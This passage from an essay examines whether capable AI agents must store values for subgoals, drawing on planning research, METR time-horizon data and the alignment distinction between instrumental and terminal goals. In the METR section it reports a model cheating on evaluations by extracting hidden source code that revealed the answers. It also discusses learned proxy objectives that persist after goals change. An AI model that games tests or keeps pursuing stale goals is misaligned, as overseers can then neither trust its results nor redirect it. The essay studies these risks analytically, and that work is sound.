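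Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that experts look further ahead than beginners, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. If experts relied on stored knowledge instead of searching, they might look less far ahead. The study used a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4 × 9 board. This game is much smaller than chess but still has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which play can continue, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

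*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes a model of how people play this game. The model rates a position by adding up weights for features of the board. It builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that looks best for both sides, and it drops moves with low ratings. At each turn it also ignores some features at random, which produces human-like oversights. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a similar model for experts, with settings based on people who had played for hours. This version extends its tree 636 times per move, which amounts to looking about five moves ahead. The paper's model of people new to a game searches less deeply and rates positions more simply.

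In these models, the weights are stored values. If one of the features is a row of three pieces with room for a fourth, its weight estimates what that subgoal is worth. Better values let a player search less, but a player who wants to win more games can both improve the values and search further. The evidence is indirect, because a model can predict people's moves well without choosing them the way people do.

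### A network that learned to plan

AlphaZero stores values by design. It is harder to tell what happens inside a network that has no search program and no built-in model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines such a network, which had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete if the board can be any size. The network has three layers and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

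The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The probes did far better with the network's activity as input than with only the board, so the network had already represented much of what it was going to do.

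The probes also showed how these plans developed. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Searching from both ends saves computation for much the same reason as knowing a halfway state. In some examples the network started on an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

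To test whether the plans affected the moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as the way to start. The table shows how often the player then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player's route: plan change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: plan change | Box's route: random change |
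|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the network searches afresh on each level, building a plan, revising it, and acting on it. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from individual examples. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network stores values, since the probes tested for future moves and not for estimates of worth. Its trained connections may well contain rules of thumb about which routes are promising.

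Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a similar network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in any kind of environment. *Learning to Decompose* reports that networks trained to find routes through graphs come to prefer subgoals like those people choose. As with Correa and colleagues' participants, this preference doesn't show that the networks store a value for each subgoal.

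### Long tasks that need no planning

Language models often fail when a task gets longer, but the computation that planning requires isn't necessarily the cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

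Even if a model is equally reliable at every step, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls as the task gets longer. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects an error, its chance of completing H steps falls to s when

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of completing every step drops to one half after 69 steps. With a probability of 0.999, this takes 693 steps. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, without any change in its ability to plan.

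The models in the experiment did worse than this formula suggests. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The models also became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors this record contained, the more likely a model was to make another. Larger models did better with long records, but not with records full of errors.

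Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The researchers measured how many numbers these models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and the models never corrected them, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

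The researchers supplied the plan in this experiment, so the results aren't evidence of a stored value, a stored action sequence or a search. They do show that a falling success rate on longer tasks isn't by itself evidence that planning has come to require too much computation, because an agent can also fail while carrying out a plan. A tester could check for this by giving an agent a correct plan for a task it has failed. If it still fails, at least part of the problem is in carrying out the plan.

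Errors in execution are another reason to divide a task, apart from the computation that search requires. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier answers from the record reduced a model's tendency to repeat mistakes, so a model might do better if it started each part of a task with a clean record. Simulations in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* suggest a similar benefit during planning. Planners that tended to lose their place in long sequences of actions could fail completely when they planned one action at a time, but reach the goal when they jumped from subgoal to subgoal.

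## Do the hardness results show that more capable AI agents must store subgoal values?

The hardness results don't show this. They show, mostly under unproved but widely accepted assumptions, that no program plans quickly and well in every long or partly hidden problem, and an agent can cope with that limit in several ways. Storing the worth of subgoals is only one of them, but it matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An agent that came to want its subgoals for their own sake might go on pursuing them after its goal had changed. The full argument has six premises:

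1. More capable agents take on longer tasks, in which they see less of the state.
2. Some of these tasks are hard in the sense of the theorems.
3. Computing power can't grow fast enough to solve them by fresh search.
4. Agents get by with stored values instead.
5. Those values belong to subgoals.
6. A stored value comes to work like something the agent wants for itself.

### Longer tasks, measured in human hours

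METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed.

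The newest measurements are the least certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones METR has only a guess at how much time a person would need. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depends heavily on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

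Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal progress. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

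Agents do less well on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with METR's figure of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. METR's 80% figures are also rougher than they look, because its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% and 50% points separately (METR, 2026).

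Agents are succeeding at longer tasks, though how much longer is disputed. But these figures don't measure the horizon H in the theorems, which is the number of decisions an agent makes, and nobody knows how to convert 12 human hours into a value of H. METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works. Agents often write in one go code that a person would build up gradually, so a task that takes a person two hours may involve few decisions. Conversely, a task can have many steps and need no planning, as when GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 numbers in a row in a test by Sinha and colleagues. The two kinds of horizon are probably connected, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

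The evidence that agents see less of the state is weaker. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, which isn't true of most jobs. However, the typical long task METR describes resembles a hidden-state problem: debugging a complex system where each repair reveals new faults, which make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. In the November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. That shows a weakness on tasks where success is hard to define, which is a separate problem from hidden state.

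### Which of these tasks are hard?

The theorems describe how the work grows over an infinite family of problems, so a single task has no complexity class. The premise must therefore be that agents' tasks come from families with no fast general method, and a task's length is poor evidence of that. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

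Real tasks may lack the features that make the proofs work, as the results on observability and the effective horizon suggest. Even if some real tasks do come from a hard family, the argument has another problem, because the theorems on storage come from equally contrived families. Under a standard assumption, some compactly described problems have no small store of good actions or values. An agent facing one of these problems would do badly with or without stored values.

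If a small store works well, the task must have some regularity that the store captures. Stored values are therefore most useful on tasks that are too long for fresh search but regular enough that a table or network can rate most of the situations the agent will meet. Go seems to be such a task, since programs such as AlphaZero play it extremely well with a trained network and a limited search. We can't learn from a hardness theorem how many of the tasks people give agents are like Go in this respect.

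### What a thousand times more computing buys

Since the cost of lookahead with two actions doubles with every level, a thousandfold increase in computing power buys only about ten more levels (2^10 is 1,024). In general, if a search has b branches per step, F times as much computing adds

$$\frac{\ln F}{\ln b}$$

levels. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent computing in October 2026 than in September. If all of that had gone into deeper lookahead with two actions, it would have bought 0.7 of a level.

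How far a thousandfold increase goes depends on the method:

| Method | Horizon before | Horizon with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead with two actions and certain results | 30 steps | 40 steps |
| Lookahead with two actions and two observations | 15 steps | 20 steps |
| Levin tree search, if the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.9 | 40 steps | 97 steps |
| Backward induction with a fixed explicit table | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

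The third row uses the guaranteed limit on how many sequences the search examines, about 2,800 for 40 steps. So the premise is right about exhaustive lookahead, especially when part of the state is hidden, but wrong about problems whose states fit in a table. A good policy helps a great deal, but it itself stores the results of earlier work.

More computing power can make an agent rely on stored values either less or more. Take a 40-step task with two possible actions at each step and no randomness. An agent that can search 30 steps ahead has to judge the last ten in some other way, for example with stored values. With about a thousand times the computing power, it can search all 40 steps and needs no stored values for this task. Similarly, the bonus given to Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird stopped helping once the bird could look eight steps ahead.

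But if the owner gives the stronger agent an 80-step task, half of the task lies beyond its search, compared with a quarter before. Owners may well do this. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents as the models improved. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If the number of decisions grew in proportion, a search would have to deepen from 40 levels to 80 within four months, which would take a trillion times as much computation.

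Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that a wider range of tasks can also favour search. If a fixed amount of training must cover twice as many kinds of task, only half as much can go towards the right behaviour for each kind. A general search procedure, which works out the behaviour when the agent needs it, then becomes a better use of the training. Whether a more capable agent stores more values therefore depends on the tasks it gets, and the theorems don't settle which effect is stronger.

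### Other ways to save computation

An agent can plan a few steps, act, look at the result and plan again, as a coding agent does whenever it runs a test and repairs what failed. Replanning works well where mistakes are easy to undo, and the agent doesn't have to prepare for results that never occur. Replanning alone isn't enough when the reward comes after the last step the agent searches, but the agent can then rate each plan by simulating what follows it under a simple policy. This method requires no stored values, and even random play was a good enough policy for it in about two thirds of Laidlaw and colleagues' problems.

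An agent can store actions instead of subgoal values. A language model trained by trial and error can choose its next action directly, and even if engineers used a critic to train it, they can delete the critic afterwards. Such an agent fetches the key in situations like those where fetching it led to reward in training, and it need not contain a number for the key's value. Feng and Zhong's circuit example shows that the best actions can be much easier to represent than their values.

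A planner can also stop at the first plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. If one in a million of the 1.1 trillion plans for a 40-step task is acceptable, an agent that tries plans at random needs a million tries on average to find an acceptable one. Finding the single best plan would take more than 500 billion. Satisficing helps little if almost every plan fails. For hidden-state problems, Lusena and colleagues also showed that fast algorithms can't always guarantee even a rough approximation.

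People also rule out whole groups of plans at once. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a plan whose first step is to shoot yourself in the foot. A human planner rejects every plan that begins this way without considering the later steps. If an agent can reject one of three actions at each of 40 steps, it has 11 million times fewer plans to consider. A rule against shooting yourself in the foot is also a stored judgement, but it is about an action and assigns no value to a subgoal.

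These methods combine easily, and most practical agents probably use several. Stored values are likely to be among them, and they have proven effective in game-playing programs, but limited computing power doesn't force an agent to use them.

### A value for everything, and none for the key

A value function gives a number to every state, whether or not anyone would call that state a subgoal. For the robot with the sticking lock, when the key lies one room before the door, γ is 0.9 and there is no deadline, the values are:

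| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| One room before the door, without the key | 0.790 |
| One room before the door, with the key | 0.878 |
| At the door, with the key | 0.976 |
| At the door, without the key | 0.030 |

Picking up the key raises the value by 0.088, and driving to the door then raises it by 0.098. Judged by these two steps, the key matters no more than any room on the way. But at the door, the value is 0.946 higher with the key than without it, because a robot that left the key behind has to drive round all 32 rooms to get it. The table contains everything the robot needs to act well, but no entry in it states how much the key is worth.

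Some designs do assign values to subgoals. A simple chess program that looks three moves ahead and counts the pieces has a value for each kind of piece, although winning pieces is only a means to winning the game. Models of people playing four-in-a-row similarly give weights to features of the board, and hierarchical planners record a value for each exit of a region. A large neural network might develop something similar, or it might spread what it has learned over millions of connections, none of which represents a subgoal by itself. Researchers would have to look inside each network to find out. The Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues did look inside a network, but for plans rather than values.

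According to Yudkowsky, a separate value for a subgoal makes sense when a condition B tends to lead to C however the agent brought B about. The agent can then look for a B that leads to C before looking for an action that leads to B. Storing one number per subgoal has the same requirement.

### When an estimate becomes a goal

Writers on alignment distinguish *instrumental* values, which an agent holds because of what they lead to, from *terminal* values, which it holds for their own sake. Yudkowsky's simplest model of a decision-maker has no instrumental values. It consists of actions, outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility for each outcome. If your sister survives pneumonia with probability 0.9 when you give her penicillin and 0.3 when you don't, and her survival has a utility of 1, then giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9. This number depends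 only on the probabilities and the utility of her survival, so it would change immediately if you learned that penicillin causes pneumonia.

But this model treats every sequence of actions as a single action, and there are exponentially many sequences. Instrumental values reappear when the planner breaks the problem into steps to save work. Yudkowsky calls them "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and says a planner should discard a stored instrumental value wherever it doesn't serve the goal it usually serves. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop has to get into the car, but wouldn't tear off its door with a steam shovel to get in.

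A real planner may not follow this advice about how to treat stored values. For example, suppose the key and a parcel lie in the room before the door, and the robot's gripper can hold only one of them. Each morning the robot starts beside them and has time for one trip. Until now it has earned 1 point for opening the door, so holding the key is worth 0.878. One morning its owner announces that opening the door no longer earns any points, and that the robot will instead earn 1 point for delivering the parcel four rooms away. Holding the parcel is therefore worth 0.9^4 = 0.656.

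| How the robot treats the worth of the key | What it does after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Works it out again from the current goal | Takes the parcel on the first morning |
| Keeps 0.878 as an estimate, and after each trip moves it a tenth of the way towards what the trip earned | Takes the key on three mornings for nothing, then the parcel |
| Counts holding the key as a reward of 0.878 in itself | Takes the key every morning |

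In the second row, the estimate falls from 0.878 to 0.790, 0.711 and 0.640, which is below the parcel's 0.656. If the robot lowered the estimate by only a fiftieth each time, it would waste 15 mornings. In the third row, experience never helps, because the robot counts each trip with the key as yielding exactly the reward it expected. All three robots behave the same as long as the door yields a reward.

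Only the robot in the last row values the key for its own sake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that instrumental values don't add up to a meaningful total, because the same good may be counted several times. For the other robots, the value of the key and the value of the open door come from the same one point, but this robot counts the key as a separate reward. If it could put the key down and pick it up again, collecting 0.878 points each time, it could earn about 4.6 points by repeating this forever without going near the door.

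Limited computing power explains why a robot would store an estimate, but not why it would fail to revise it. The robot could store a note of the goal that each value serves, such as "key: for the door", which would take one extra entry per value. When the owner changed the goal, the robot could immediately discard the outdated values, though it would then have to compute or learn new ones. Correa and colleagues' model of human planning does something similar, since the value of each place in their equation depends on the destination.

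Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why an agent might still end up like the robot in the last row. They consider a training process that produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach some objective. If the process favours systems that decide quickly, it may give them an objective that is easy to compute from what they can observe, even if that objective is only a proxy for the intended one. For example, a baby that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out, after stubbing its toe, that pain signals injury and that injury makes having children less likely. Babies don't need this reasoning because evolution made pain bad in itself.

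Yudkowsky's essay seems to take the opposite side. He calls it a mistake to think that a creature that cared only about its genetic fitness would starve unless it also valued food for its own sake. The two claims are compatible, because a creature with enough knowledge and time to think would eat to avoid the consequences it foresaw, and a baby can't foresee them. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, training puts the substitute objective there from the start, rather than the agent's estimates slowly turning into wants. Nothing corrects that objective as long as it agrees with the intended goal in every training situation. If engineers varied the goal during training, an agent that kept pursuing the key would score badly. The argument therefore identifies a pressure on training, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in current systems.

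John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in a 2025 post, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, that the two kinds of goal also differ in how an agent pursues them. Someone whose only goal is to bake a cake doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the same person goes out to buy cocoa powder for the cake, a melted oven or broken eggs would defeat the purpose of the errand. An agent pursuing an instrumental goal therefore has a reason to leave the rest of the plan intact. Wentworth and Lorell see this as a hopeful sign for building AI systems that don't disrupt what others are doing.

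An agent can lose that limit when it stores a subgoal's value as a single number. The robot that stored one value for "holds the key" took the fast route and arrived with an empty battery, because that value didn't reflect what the rest of the plan needed. Storing an instrumental goal this way removes much of what makes it friendly, even if the agent still revises the number when its goal changes.

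Richard Ngo doubts that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is sharp. In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, he compares goals to genes. Some genes are so basic that other genes have evolved around them, and they look like the purpose of the whole organism, but evolution would replace them if it could do so without breaking everything that depends on them. Similarly, a strategy that began as a means can become hard to give up because later strategies rely on it. Ngo would therefore describe an agent by which of its goals can override or replace which others. Some human wants, such as the taste of something sweet, do seem plainly terminal, since people feel them even when they have good reasons not to eat. Other values lie between the two kinds. People come to care about a job or a craft that they took up for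 money, yet their attachment still weakens if the work goes badly for long enough. The robot that needs three wasted mornings, or fifteen, is a simpler case of such a value.

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, notes that people easily mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two usually occur together, and he recommends thought experiments that separate them. With an AI agent, a tester can actually separate the two by changing the goal, telling the agent, and counting how many times it still goes for the key. If it never stops, the tester should first check that it understood the change, because an agent that still believes opening the door is rewarded would also keep going for the key.
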